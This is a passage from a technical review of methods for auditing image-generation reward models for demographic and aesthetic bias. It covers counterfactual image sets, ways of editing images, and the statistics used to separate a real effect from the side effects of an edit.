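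Pictures made this way form a matched set. They are generated separately and share a scene description, but differ in a named attribute and in some details nobody asked for. In *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) built a small example, PAIRS, with the commercial generator Midjourney. They first generated a person in a scene, such as cooking dinner. They then used Midjourney's "variation" command, which draws a similar picture, with a prompt that named a different person, such as "a Black woman cooking dinner". They repeated this until they had a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman and a white man in nearly the same kitchen.

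PAIRS has 200 images, four for each of 50 scenes. Twenty scenes show people whose occupation is ambiguous, such as a person in scrubs who could be a doctor or a nurse. Another 20 show everyday activities, and the last 10 show situations that an observer could mistake for a crime, such as someone opening a window from outside.

Fraser and Kiritchenko checked the sets by eye and accepted small differences in the background if they seemed irrelevant to how a person would interpret the picture. They argue that it is also a problem if these differences increase a model's bias. That is a fair point when testing whether a model treats similar pictures alike, but it doesn't explain why the woman in the kitchen scored higher than the man, which might be due to a background difference such as a shinier saucepan. Chance differences average out over many scenes, but 50 isn't many, and a difference that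 always favours the same group wouldn't average out.

### Sharing attention maps

Prompt-to-Prompt, a method by Hertz and colleagues, also keeps the layout fixed. It uses the cross-attention inside the generator, through which each location in the picture draws on the words of the prompt:

M = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)
output = MV

Q contains one vector for each location in the picture, K and V contain one vector for each word, and d is the length of the vectors in Q and K. Each row of M holds one location's weights for the words, so the column for "doctor" is a map of where the doctor is.

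Prompt-to-Prompt generates both pictures from the same noise. For a fraction p of the denoising steps, it replaces the second picture's attention weights M with the first picture's, while the values V still come from the new prompt. A location that drew heavily on "male" in the first picture draws just as heavily on "female" in the second. The person stays in the same place, and most of the room usually does too.

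With a high p, the woman may have to fit the outline of a man with short hair, and the edit may fail. A low p allows any hairstyle, but the room may change as well. Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) used the method in *SocialCounterfactuals* to build the dataset of the same name. They drew p at random between 0.1 and 0.9, generated 100 versions of every set and filtered the results.

Their captions combined 260 occupations with four opening phrases, such as "A photo of a". Each set varied two attributes at a time, out of six races, two genders and five physical characteristics (skinny, obese, young, old and tattooed). A set that varied race and gender thus had 12 pictures of, say, a construction worker. All of this added up to 5,408,000 images, which went through three filters:

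| Attributes varied | Images per set | Sets generated | After CLIP similarity filter | After filter for unsafe content | After attribute filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and gender | 12 | 104,000 | 13,147 | 13,035 | 7,936 |
| Physical characteristic and gender | 10 | 104,000 | 7,254 | 7,149 | 5,052 |
| Physical characteristic and race | 30 | 104,000 | 958 | 932 | 836 |

The finished dataset has 13,824 sets with 170,832 images and covers 158 of the 260 occupations.

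The first filter required a CLIP similarity above 0.2 between each image and its caption, and between the images of a set. It removed 93% of all sets, but most images may have been fine, because one bad image was enough to remove a set. If 85% of images passed independently of each other, fewer than 1% of the sets with 30 images would remain. CLIP usually gives even quite different photographs a similarity above 0.2, so the filter can't have done much to keep the backgrounds alike.

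The third filter tested whether CLIP could recognise the intended attributes. To measure its effect, Howard and colleagues examined 1,200 race–gender images that hadn't yet gone through it and judged 90.8% to be correct. In 5.2% they couldn't tell the person's gender, usually because the person was facing away. Stable Diffusion also failed to draw a woman in 12 of 100 images meant to show a Middle Eastern woman, but never failed to draw a Middle Eastern man. After the filter, the share of correct images rose to 97.5%.

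These percentages apply only to the sets that vary race and gender, where CLIP had to recognise the gender in all 12 images and the race in at least nine. For the sets that vary race and physical characteristics, CLIP had to recognise the race in only 13 of 30 images and the characteristic in eight. Random guessing among five characteristics would get six right on average.

An image can also match its caption and still be a bad counterfactual. The "football players" in SocialCounterfactuals play American football if they are White, Black or Latino, and soccer if they are Indian, Asian or Middle Eastern. Howard and colleagues suspect this is because "football" means different sports in different countries. A scorer that scores helmets higher than shorts would appear racially biased on these pictures. In pictures of hairdressers, the image generator often applied the race in the caption to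 the client instead of the hairdresser. Farmers of every race had darker skin than people in other occupations, presumably because the farmers in the training photographs had spent time in the sun.

Howard and colleagues also tried to vary religion, but left it out because of the same problem. The pictures for "Christian", "Atheist" and "Agnostic" looked nearly identical, and where they did differ, it was mostly because the generator had changed the person's race. Abdel Magid and colleagues, who used all three matched sets to audit reward models, describe the sets as varying only in demographic attributes, but the football players show that this is only approximately true.

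Attention maps can also be used to change objects and style. To turn a dog into a cat, the generator keeps the dog's map and fills it with a cat, which can produce a cat with a dog's build. To change the style, a researcher can add "a watercolour of" to the prompt and keep the maps of all the other words. But a watercolour has softer edges, paler colours and less detail than a photograph across the whole picture, and these differences are part of the style. The researcher can still keep the same objects in the same places, but a higher score might reflect the paler colours alone.

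### Moving along a direction in latent space

A latent space is the space of internal vectors from which a generator draws its pictures. Similar vectors generally give similar pictures. To find a direction for an attribute such as smiling, researchers label many pictures and fit a flat boundary between the vectors of smiling and unsmiling faces. The direction n is the vector of length 1 that points straight across this boundary. The edit is then

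z′ = z + αn

where z is the vector of the base image and α is the dose. This makes it easy to produce a graded series, from a faint smile to a broad one.

Directions often overlap. If the women in the labelled pictures smile more than the men, the direction from man to woman will contain some smiling. Suppose the inner product of the two directions is 0.6. Moving two units towards "woman" then also moves the face 1.2 units towards "smiling". Subtracting the overlap fixes this:

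n(gender only) = n(gender) − 0.6 × n(smiling)

A step in the new direction leaves the smiling coordinate unchanged. However, researchers can only subtract attributes they thought of and labelled. The generator may also turn equal steps in latent space into unequal changes in the picture, so researchers still have to check the edited images.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, generates a face from such a vector in one pass. It learns to make pictures that a second network, trained alongside it, can't tell from real ones. CausalFace, the third matched set, comes from a GAN. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) created the faces to test face-recognition systems in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*. Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) named the set and used it to test CLIP in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*.

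CausalFace starts from 100 random faces. Each face has six prototypes, a man and a woman for each of three apparent races (Asian, Black and White), with the clothing, background and facial proportions as similar as possible. Each prototype then has nine variations in age, nine in smiling, seven in lighting and four in pose. Including the prototype itself, that makes 30 pictures per prototype and 18,000 in total.

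Liang and colleagues also had people check the faces. According to Hausladen and colleagues, nine annotators rated each attribute of each image, and the average ratings suggest that the edits worked equally well for all groups. The original study reports 555,000 annotations but only 10,200 unique faces, so annotators may not have checked all 18,000 images in the larger version.

To check for side effects of the editing, Hausladen and colleagues counted how often each pixel was darker in the woman's version than in the man's across all 100 starting faces. The largest differences were in the hair and beard regions, as expected. But the background was also slightly darker for women and the clothing slightly darker for men, by about 4% in brightness. Among the racial groups, Asian faces had the lightest backgrounds and White faces the darkest. A person comparing two pictures would hardly notice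 these differences, but they could shift every face's score in the same direction and so change the average.

Smiling also changed the average brightness, so Hausladen and colleagues rescaled the pixel values of each smiling picture to match the brightness of the face in its prototype. The correction barely changed CLIP's similarities with their prompts, but a model trained to judge aesthetics may be more sensitive to brightness.

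A GAN can only edit faces it has generated, unless another model first finds a vector for a given photograph. A diffusion autoencoder includes such a model, an encoder that compresses a photograph into one vector for the general content. A separate noise map keeps the fine details, and a diffusion model reconstructs the photograph from both. An edit shifts only the vector. Mannering and colleagues used this method on 100 faces from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes. They edited every attribute in every face at four random strengths, which gave 16,000 images.

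The labels in CelebA-HQ include "attractive", "young" and "wearing lipstick", which are likely to go together in pictures of celebrities. Mannering and colleagues found that the edits towards these three labels were among the five that correlated most strongly with PickScore's scores. PickScore may reward each of them separately, but the results would look similar if the edit towards "attractive" also made people younger and added lipstick. Annotators could help tell these explanations apart by rating how old people look in the "attractive" edits.

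### Inpainting and written instructions

Inpainting gives the tightest control over the surroundings, because the generator only has to fill in a masked region. Pixels outside the mask usually still change a little, because many generators work on a compressed version of the picture and can't restore it perfectly. Pasting the original pixels back outside the mask undoes these changes exactly.

When a generator redraws a masked region to turn a man into a woman, the shape of the mask affects the result. A tight mask around a short-haired man's head leaves no room for long hair, but a larger one lets the generator redraw part of the wall behind him. The new face doesn't have to resemble the old one, so the woman may have a different nose, expression and age. She also keeps the man's hands and shoulders, which are outside the mask. The reward model's score may change because of this mismatch,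 or because the filled region has a slightly different texture.

Instruction-based editors, which became common in 2025 and 2026, need no mask. They take a picture and a request such as "make this person a woman and keep everything else the same", and generate a completely new picture. They handle hair, hands and shadows together, so the result often looks more natural than an inpainted one. But nothing forces the editor to copy any pixels from the original, even when the request says to keep everything else the same.

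What such an editor preserves depends on its training examples. InstructPix2Pix, an early editor of this kind, was trained on image pairs made with Prompt-to-Prompt. If the women in such pairs smile more than the men, the editor can learn to add a smile when it changes a man into a woman. It could learn to lighten or smooth skin in the same way. Unintended changes also build up over successive edits, so it is better to make every version directly from the base image.

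Mannering and colleagues made one pair of faces with two generators. They prompted Stable Diffusion v1.5, a 2022 model, for an attractive face, then gave a blurred copy of the result to GPT-Image-2, a 2026 model, and asked for an unattractive face with the same structure. All four reward models they tried scored the Stable Diffusion face higher, despite its visible flaws. This shows that an image from a newer generator can score lower than one from a much older generator, but not how much of the gap is due to attractiveness, since the generator and all the fine details changed too.

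The three matched sets date from 2023, before this generation of editing models. A researcher who rebuilt PAIRS today could probably get more closely matched pairs, but would have to measure the side effects of the edits again.

### A portrait changed from man to woman

Suppose a base image shows a man of about 45 with short hair, stubble and a neutral expression, sitting in front of a window in a grey shirt. A researcher prompts an editing model to make him a woman, and the new image differs from the original in ten ways. The example is invented, but each change is plausible.

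| Change in the picture | Part of apparent gender? | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower jaw and higher eyebrows | Yes | Ask people which gender they see |
| No stubble | Yes | Ask people which gender they see |
| Longer hair | Depends on the definition | Add a version with short hair |
| Lipstick | Depends on the definition | Add a version without it |
| Slight smile | No | Rate the expression |
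| Looks 35 instead of 45 | No | Rate the age |
| Lighter skin | No | Compare L* on the cheeks and on the wall |
| Smoother skin | No | Compare fine detail on the cheeks |
| Blouse instead of grey shirt | No, unless clothing is included | Compare the region below the neck |
| Brighter window | No | Compare the pixels outside the person |

It is hard to decide whether hair and lipstick should change when an edit changes a person's gender. Hausladen and colleagues count hair and beards as part of gender, which is reasonable for measuring how a scorer treats people who look like typical women or men. A researcher who wants to know whether the face alone matters would keep the hair the same. Either definition works, but the researcher has to choose one before scoring, because afterwards it is tempting to pick the one with the more interesting result.

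Hausladen and colleagues compared CausalFace pictures that differed in a single attribute and measured how much CLIP's associations with words such as "friendly" or "powerful" changed. Smiling changed these associations more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age. The largest differences were between faces from different random starting points within the same demographic group. If an edit meant to change gender accidentally creates a new person, the new identity can therefore easily have a bigger effect than the change of gender.

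### Checking an edit before scoring it

The first check is whether the edit made the intended change. An attribute classifier can do this for thousands of pictures, but it makes mistakes too. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used vision-language models to label the gender and ethnicity of people in generated videos. They found that single models were often unstable or reported attributes that weren't there, so they combined the answers of three. But two of the three were from the Qwen family, and related models may make the same mistakes.

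Skin tone is particularly hard to check automatically. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that estimates of it depended heavily on lighting and shading, so the table above lists the wall as something to measure as well. If the wall also became lighter, the editor probably changed the exposure of the whole picture.

Researchers check for identity drift by using a face-recognition network to turn each face into a vector, then comparing the vectors from before and after the edit. This works well for edits that change only the background or style. It is harder to say how similar the vectors should be after a change of gender, because a successful edit has to alter the face. A fixed similarity threshold may also be stricter for some groups than for others. Liang and colleagues found that three face-recognition systems were less accurate for Black and East Asian faces than for White ones.

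A perceptual distance can measure how much the surroundings changed. It compares the two pictures using a neural network's features, so it is less sensitive than a pixel-by-pixel comparison to shifts that people wouldn't notice. The comparison should leave out the area the person covers in either version, or longer hair will count as a changed background. Averaging the differences over all pairs, as Hausladen and colleagues did, also helps, because a 4% change in brightness would pass almost any test of a single pair.

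Human reviewers notice errors that nobody thought to measure, such as the wrong kind of football. But they are slow and tend to overlook small changes that a scorer may still detect. Howard and colleagues considered manual filtering impractical for more than five million images, so they filtered with CLIP instead.

This raises a problem when the scorer is built on CLIP, as PickScore, HPSv2 and the LAION predictor are. A shared blind spot isn't always harmful. The LAION predictor computes its score from CLIP's image vector alone, so a background change that leaves this vector identical can't change the score. The same change could still affect PickScore and HPSv2, because their fine-tuning may have made them sensitive to details that the original CLIP ignores.

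The greater danger is that CLIP recognises the right attribute from the wrong cue. If CLIP relies partly on an apron to recognise a woman, a picture can pass the filter because of the apron. A CLIP-based scorer may then respond to the apron too, and the test would report the apron's effect as an effect of gender. The filter also removes women whom CLIP doesn't recognise as women, perhaps because they have short hair or wear a helmet, so the test would leave out the people the scorer is most likely to misread.

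Howard and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may introduce bias from CLIP, but say that it raised the share of correct images and that training on the dataset reduced bias in other models as well. Neither result shows which correct images the filter threw away. To find out, someone would have to sample the rejected sets, have people pick out the good ones, and compare scores on these with scores on the sets CLIP accepted.

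Replacing CLIP with a newer model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. One of the three models Cai and colleagues used for labelling was Qwen2-VL, which HPSv3 is also built on.

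## Turning pairs of scores into a measured effect

A single counterfactual pair gives one score difference, which may depend as much on the particular picture as on the factor. Researchers therefore average over many pairs and estimate how far off the average might be. The choice of average, units and test can change the size of a finding and sometimes its sign.

### Averaging over base images

If Δᵢ is the score difference for base image i, the average over n base images is

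Δ̄ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

Here are invented scores for five pictures before and after an edit that makes their colours stronger.

| Picture | Base score | Edited score | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 18.0 | 18.3 | +0.3 |
| Portrait | 21.5 | 21.7 | +0.2 |
| Forest | 19.2 | 19.6 | +0.4 |
| Kitchen | 22.4 | 22.5 | +0.1 |
| Dog | 20.1 | 20.6 | +0.5 |
| Average | 20.24 | 20.54 | +0.30 |

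The kitchen image scores 4.4 points more than the harbour image before any edit. Each image's composition, sharpness and subject contribute to both of its scores, so they cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. The remaining differences range only from 0.1 to 0.5.

If we lost track of which edited picture came from which base image, the difference between the two averages would still be 0.30. But the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's average and the true one, would be 1.08 instead of 0.07, which is too large to detect an effect of 0.30. Without pairing, we would need nearly 1,200 pictures of each kind to match the precision of these five pairs.

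The average can also hide opposite responses. A scorer might add half a point when colours get stronger in a dull landscape and subtract half a point when they get stronger in a street full of neon signs. With equal numbers of both, Δ̄ would be zero. A plot of the individual differences or separate averages for each type of picture would reveal this.

### Graded doses and the inverted U

With several doses, each base image has a whole series of differences:

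Δᵢ(d) = rᵢ(d) − rᵢ(0)

where rᵢ(d) is the score of picture i after an edit of dose d. In his audit of skin lightness, Xu shifted L* by −15, −10, −5, 0, +5, +10 and +15 and compared each version with its own original. An inverted U is a response in which the unedited image scores highest and edits in either direction lower the score.

Xu summarises the response with two numbers. The fidelity index measures the penalty on both sides of the original, and the asymmetry measures any preference for one direction that is left over. The audit defines both in words. Formulas that fit the description and the signs of its results are

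fidelity index = −[Δ̄(+D) + Δ̄(−D)] / 2
asymmetry = Δ̄(+D) − Δ̄(−D)

where D is the largest dose. A positive fidelity index means that the edited versions lose points on average, and a negative asymmetry means that darkening scores better than lightening. Halving the asymmetry would fit Xu's description equally well, so it's safer to compare his values with one another than to work backwards from them to the scores at each dose.

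If a scorer takes off 0.18 points at both −15 and +15, the fidelity index is 0.18 and the asymmetry is zero. If it instead adds 0.05 points at −15 and takes off 0.25 at +15, the index is still positive, at 0.10, even though the darkened picture scores higher than the original. A positive index therefore isn't enough to establish an inverted U. Xu also requires a significant loss on each side. On generated faces, HPSv2 had a positive index but failed this test.

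Fitting a straight line to all the doses seems simpler, but it can go badly wrong. Take a scorer whose response is exactly symmetric, with Δ̄(d) = −0.0008 × d². It takes off 0.02 points at a dose of 5 in either direction, 0.08 at 10 and 0.18 at 15. The slope of the best-fitting line depends entirely on which doses the researcher included:

| Doses, in steps of 5 | Slope per unit of lightness | What the slope seems to show |
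|---|---|---|
| −15 to +15 | 0 | No response to lightness |
| −5 to +15 | −0.008 | A preference for darker skin |
| −15 to +5 | +0.008 | A preference for lighter skin |

A range of doses can easily become lopsided by accident. Discarding every dose that causes clipping usually removes more doses from the bright end than from the dark end, and the fitted line then has a slope that has nothing to do with the factor. Xu gives the mixed signs of the fitted slopes on real faces as evidence that such slopes are unreliable. Adding a squared term to the line helps, but plotting Δ̄ at every dose is better because it doesn't assume any shape.

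Even a balanced range may be balanced on only one scale. Xu also measured skin tone with the individual typology angle (ITA), a scale from dermatology:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

A cheek with L* = 65 and b* = 18 has an ITA of 40°. Lowering L* by 15 takes it to 0°, while raising L* by 15 takes it only to 59°. A scorer that penalised every degree of change equally would therefore lower its score more for the darkening and appear biased against it. This is partly why it helps to measure the dose in the edited picture as well as setting it in the program. On Xu's photographs, ITA rose by about 2° per unit of lightness and moved consistently in the right direction for nearly 98% of the faces.

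### Regression, ranks and correlations

Matched sets often have no base image, since none of the pictures is the original. Abdel Magid and colleagues used regression for these sets. They fitted a separate equation for each scorer, dataset and prompt:

score = β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × (race × gender) + error

The last coefficient, the interaction, measures whether the gender gap differs between racial groups. Suppose men average 0.30 and women 0.10 in group A, while men average 0 and women −0.40 in group B. With men in group A as the reference, β₀ is 0.30, β₁ is −0.30, β₂ is −0.20 and β₃ is −0.20. Women score 0.20 less than men in group A, and the gap is another 0.20 wider in group B. (With more than two racial groups, β₁ and β₃ become lists of coefficients.)

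In this coding, β₂ is the gender gap in group A alone, while the average gap over both groups is −0.30. Abdel Magid and colleagues describe β₂ as the mean score for women minus the mean for men. When the equation includes an interaction, that description is true only if the analyst codes race so that its values average to zero. Comparing such coefficients across studies therefore requires checking the coding first.

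The equation also has no term for the matched set that a picture belongs to, so differences between sets end up in the error. For the five pictures above, a regression of this kind would find the right effect, 0.30, with the useless standard error of 1.08. Giving each base image its own intercept brings it back to 0.07. Xu does this in a second analysis:

score = α(base image) + β × attribute + γ × artifact

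Here γ is the effect of a measured edit artifact, such as the share of clipped pixels.

Abdel Magid and colleagues also ranked the pictures within each matched set, with 1 for the highest score, and averaged the ranks for each racial group. Ranking keeps the comparison within the set and doesn't depend on the scorer's units. They chose it to capture a consistent order even where the score differences are small, but it discards the size of those differences. Suppose group A's picture scores 0.01 points higher than group B's in nine sets and one point lower in the tenth. Group A then has the better average rank, 1.1 against 1.9, while group B has the higher average score. Ranks also depend on how many groups there are. Dropping from first to last moves a picture down one rank in a set of two and five ranks in a set of six.

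For their edits of facial attributes, Mannering and colleagues used a third method, the correlation between the score and the edit strength, which ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. A correlation depends partly on how much the scores vary for other reasons, so it can mislead when used to compare scorers, even though it has no units. Suppose an edit typically moves the score by 0.3 points. If the base images' scores also vary by 0.3 points, the correlation is 0.71. If they vary by 0.9 points, it falls to 0.32, although the scorer's response to the edit is the same. Subtracting each face's average score first would remove most of this problem.

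PickScore's correlation of 0.64 with the "attractive" edit, against 0.30 for ImageReward, doesn't show that PickScore responds twice as strongly, because ImageReward's scores may vary more from face to face. Comparing attributes within one scorer is fairer because the faces are the same, but an edit strength of 0.5 may change a face a lot for one attribute and hardly at all for another. A correlation, like a straight-line fit, can also miss an inverted U completely, because the rise and fall cancel out.

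For unedited photographs, Mannering and colleagues used a LASSO regression, which predicts the score from all 40 labels at once while a penalty pushes the coefficients towards zero. They raised the penalty and noted when each label's coefficient reached zero. The last label left is the most useful single predictor of the score, but a label can also stay in the model because it is correlated with something nobody labelled, such as good lighting.

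### Points, probabilities and standard deviations

All of these estimates except the ranks and correlations are in the scorer's own units, which aren't comparable between scorers. Mannering and colleagues scored the faces from Stable Diffusion v1.5 and GPT-Image-2 under the same prompt, "a photo of a face", so the Bradley–Terry formula converts the gap between the two scores into a predicted chance that people prefer the Stable Diffusion face.

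The gap has to be on the scale used in training, and published scores aren't always on that scale. ImageReward's training applied the formula more or less directly to the model's output. PickScore multiplies a cosine by a learned constant. Its published scores are above 20, and a cosine can't exceed 1, so they must already include the constant. The code on PickScore's model card, which the PaddleNLP library reproduces, multiplies by the constant before calculating probabilities.

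HPSv2's scoring code returns the cosine without a multiplier. HPSv2.1, which the *HPS v2* code repository describes as a later version trained on higher-quality data, evidently does the same, because its scores for the two faces are 0.30 and 0.26. Training needs a multiplier, though, because without one a gap of 0.04 would give the higher-scoring image only a 51% chance of winning. HPSv2 is fine-tuned from CLIP, which learns its multiplier during training and reaches the permitted maximum of 100. If fine-tuning left the multiplier near 100, the gap of 0.04 is about 4 on the training scale.

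| Scorer | Attractive face, Stable Diffusion v1.5 | Unattractive face, GPT-Image-2 | Published gap | Gap on the training scale | Predicted chance that people prefer the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 57% |
| PickScore | 20.52 | 20.03 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 62% |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.04 | about 4 | 98% |

The smallest published gap therefore corresponds to by far the strongest preference. The 98% is approximate because the two scores are rounded. The true gap could be from 0.03 to 0.05, which corresponds to a preference of 95% to 99%. With a multiplier of 50 instead of 100, the preference would be 88%, still well above the other two.

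The probabilities in the last column are the models' predictions. They don't measure the share of real people who would prefer the face from Stable Diffusion, and they may be overconfident. In the benchmark published with HPSv3, HPSv2 agreed with 83.3% of human choices on its own test set but only 63.8% on PickScore's. A model that disagrees with human choices about a third of the time on unfamiliar data should rarely predict a probability of 98%.

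The same conversion casts doubt on one of Xu's conclusions. He calls HPSv2 practically insensitive to skin lightness because its fidelity index on real faces is −0.0008, about 90 times smaller than the LAION predictor's. But he appears to have used the raw cosine, since the values are so small. Multiplying by 100 changes the index to −0.08, nearly as large as PickScore's 0.088 though opposite in sign. It also changes the asymmetry from 0.0022 to 0.22, which would correspond to a 55% chance that the lightest version beats the darkest. HPSv2 shifted skin tone noticeably in best-of-n selection, and Xu takes this to show that selection can amplify a score-level effect "too small to matter", but the effect may have looked that small only because of the units.

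The conversion to a preference probability doesn't work for every scorer. The LAION predictor was trained on ratings of single pictures, so its score differences are points on a rating scale. VQAScore is the probability of a "Yes" to a question about the picture. CLIP's multiplier is meant for matching pictures with captions. HPSv3 predicts a spread as well as a mean, so its mean scores alone don't determine the preference probability.

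Dividing each difference by the scorer's standard deviation works for every scorer, because the multiplier cancels and we don't need to know it. A value of 2 then means that the edit moves the score by twice the typical distance between a picture's score and the average score. Abdel Magid and colleagues standardised their scores this way within each dataset and scorer.

But the result depends on which pictures are used to calculate the standard deviation. Mannering and colleagues report HPSv2.1's scores for faces from three generators before any optimisation. The standard deviation is 0.009 for PixArt-α, 0.013 for SDXL-Turbo and 0.018 for SD-Turbo. HPSv2.1's gap of 0.04 between the two faces is therefore between 2.2 and 4.4 standard deviations, though the comparison is rough because the generated faces had a different prompt. In a collection that also included landscapes and cartoons, the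 standard deviation would probably be larger, so the same gap would equal fewer standard deviations.

Probabilities are better for measuring how strongly a reward model prefers one version to another. Standard deviations are more useful for predicting which picture will be selected, as long as they come from pictures that compete with one another. An edit that adds half a point to a picture's score will often decide the winner among candidates whose scores differ by 0.2 points, but rarely among candidates whose scores differ by 3. A study that reports the raw differences along with both conversions lets readers choose the measure that suits their question.

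### How many pictures are there really?

Most scorers give the same picture the same score every time, so there's no measurement noise to average out. The uncertainty comes from the choice of base images, since another 210 faces would have given a slightly different average. Xu estimated it with the bootstrap, which draws 210 base images at random from the original 210, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and then recalculates the effect. This is repeated 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

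Whenever the computer draws a face, it has to take all of that face's edited versions along. The six differences for one face aren't independent, because the calculation subtracts the same base score from each of them. If that score happens to be unusually high, all six differences come out too low. A standard formula gives the number of independent observations that such data are worth:

effective number = n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

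Here n is the number of base images, m is the number of edited versions of each, and ρ is the correlation between differences from the same base image. With 210 faces, six edits and an assumed correlation of 0.6, the 1,260 differences give the same precision as 315 independent ones. Treating all 1,260 as independent would make the confidence interval half as wide as it should be.

Using several base images of the same person causes the same problem. Xu's small pilot study on body shape used 311 video frames of only 62 athletes. When he counted every frame separately, body shape seemed to have a significant effect on PickScore and ImageReward scores. Neither effect was significant when he combined each person's frames.

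Generated pictures can be related too. Xu's 54 generated faces come from three scenes, three seeds and six skin tones, so there are only nine combinations of scene and seed. Faces from the same combination probably share much of their layout and lighting. Resampling the 54 faces individually may therefore give intervals that are too narrow. Resampling the nine combinations would be more cautious. CausalFace has the same structure on a larger scale, since all its pictures come from 100 starting faces.

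### Many tests and the most different pair

Audits usually test more than one effect. If a researcher runs 100 tests with the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about five will look significant even if the scorer responds to none of the factors tested. Abdel Magid and colleagues apply that threshold to the coefficients of a separate regression for every scorer, dataset and prompt, so a significant result for a single prompt is weak evidence of an effect, much weaker than a pattern that recurs across datasets.

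The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the results that an analysis declares significant. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th one with 0.05 × k/m. It then accepts every result up to the last one that falls below its limit. Xu applied it to eight tests of whether responses to skin lightness differ between population groups:

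| Position | p-value | Limit | Below the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.00625 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.01875 | No |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.025 | No |
| 5 to 8 | 0.155 to 0.613 | 0.031 to 0.05 | No |

The third result would have counted as significant on its own. After the correction, only the first two remain, both from HPSv2.

The correction can't help if the researcher picks the most striking comparison and doesn't count the others. Xu's photographs show people from seven groups, which makes 21 possible pairs. Even if the scorer treated all seven groups identically, the highest and lowest group averages would differ by nearly two standard errors on average, just by chance. The most different pair would pass an ordinary significance test about 40% of the time.

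For the LAION predictor, East Asian and Indian faces differed most in asymmetry (p = 0.014). Xu then tested all the groups together by repeatedly shuffling the group labels among the faces and counting how often the gap between the highest and lowest group was as large as the real one. The p-value for this test is 0.422 in his text but 0.155 in his table of results, which gives 0.422 for a different test. With either value, there is little evidence of a difference between groups.

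A result that isn't significant doesn't show that the model treats the groups alike. Each of Xu's groups had only 30 faces, so the test could easily miss a moderate difference. The confidence interval is more informative than the significance test because it gives the largest difference consistent with the data.

### When a sensitivity counts as a bias

A scorer that ignored every change in a picture would be useless, so a measured effect isn't automatically a bias. We also need to know what the difference should have been:

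bias = measured score difference − intended score difference

The intended difference depends on whether the prompt asked for the factor and on what the score is meant to measure.

| Edit | Prompt | Score is meant to measure | Intended difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man to woman | "a doctor" | Fit to the prompt | Zero |
| Man to woman | "a female doctor" | Fit to the prompt | Positive |
| Stronger colours | "a harbour" | Fit to the prompt | Zero |
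| Stronger colours | "a harbour" | What people like | Whatever people prefer |
| Blur | "a harbour" | Technical quality | Negative |
| Blur | "a blurry snapshot of a harbour" | Fit to the prompt | Positive |

A scorer that doesn't respond to a change can therefore also be biased. If it gives both doctors the same score when the prompt asks for a woman, it has failed. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that reward models make a more serious mistake of this kind by penalising deliberately ugly or low-quality pictures even when the prompt requests them.

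Pictures of a male nurse and a female nurse fit the prompt "a nurse" equally well. Someone might defend a higher score for the woman as a reasonable guess about what the user wanted, since most nurses are women, but choosing pictures by score doesn't preserve the proportions of men and women in a profession. If 60% of the people in a profession are women and the scorer gives women a small advantage, choosing the higher-scoring picture from otherwise equal pairs gives a woman every time.

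If a score is meant to measure what people like, researchers can estimate the intended difference by showing people the base image and the edited version and counting their choices. If 60% prefer the stronger colours, the intended difference on the training scale is about 0.4, the log-odds of 60%. A scorer with a difference of 0.6 exaggerates a real preference by about 0.2.

The answer also depends on whom the researchers ask. Discussing the LAION predictor in *The Algorithmic Gaze*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) argue that personal taste and cultural values determine what people find aesthetic, so a single score inevitably represents some people's taste better than others'. Even a scorer that matches its own annotators perfectly can poorly predict what other users like.

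If people vote for pictures of attractive faces, a reward model that favours such faces predicts their votes correctly but is a biased measure of image quality. Mannering and colleagues propose that a preference score should depend on attractiveness only when the prompt explicitly asks for it. This is a decision about what the score is for, so it can't be settled by collecting more votes.

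## Separating the factor from the side effects of the edit

Even a careful edit leaves traces that can move the score along with the factor. In the simplest case the two effects add up:

measured difference = effect of the factor + effect of the edit's traces

The score difference within one pair of images combines the effect of the factor with the effect of any other changes made by the edit. Researchers can estimate the effect of these side changes with a placebo edit, which resembles the real edit but leaves the factor alone. They can also measure the side changes and include them in a regression, or compare two images that both have the same side changes. In an audit released as a preprint in August 2026, Xu used placebo edits and regression to study skin lightness and body width. Some of his controls work well, but others do less than he claims.

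### Skin lightness in photographs and in generated faces

Xu took 210 photographs from FairFace, a collection of faces labelled by race, gender and age. He also generated 54 faces with SDXL, an open image generator, by combining three scenes, three seeds and six skin tones from the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from very light to very dark skin. For each face, a program located the skin by its colour, shifted its lightness (L*) by up to 15 units in either direction and feathered the border. This made seven versions of each face, including the original. The three scorers that take a prompt were given "a photo" for every image.

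The table gives the fidelity index (the average loss at the two largest doses) and the asymmetry (negative when darkening scores better than lightening). A dagger marks results that stayed significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

| Scorer | Fidelity index, generated faces | Fidelity index, photographs | Asymmetry, generated faces | Asymmetry, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | −0.005 | +0.074† | −0.211† | +0.032† |
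| PickScore | +0.256† | +0.088† | −0.051 | −0.008 |
| ImageReward | −0.019 | +0.012 | +0.014 | +0.016 |
| HPSv2 | +0.0013† | −0.0008† | −0.0027† | +0.0022† |

On the photographs, scores from both the LAION predictor and PickScore followed an inverted U, falling with either lightening or darkening. The LAION predictor's small positive asymmetry means lightening lowered its score slightly less than darkening did.

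On the generated faces, darkening the skin raised the LAION predictor's score and lightening it lowered the score. This asymmetry was more than six times as large as on photographs and had the opposite sign. PickScore's scores followed an inverted U on both sets, but the penalty was about three times as large on the generated faces.

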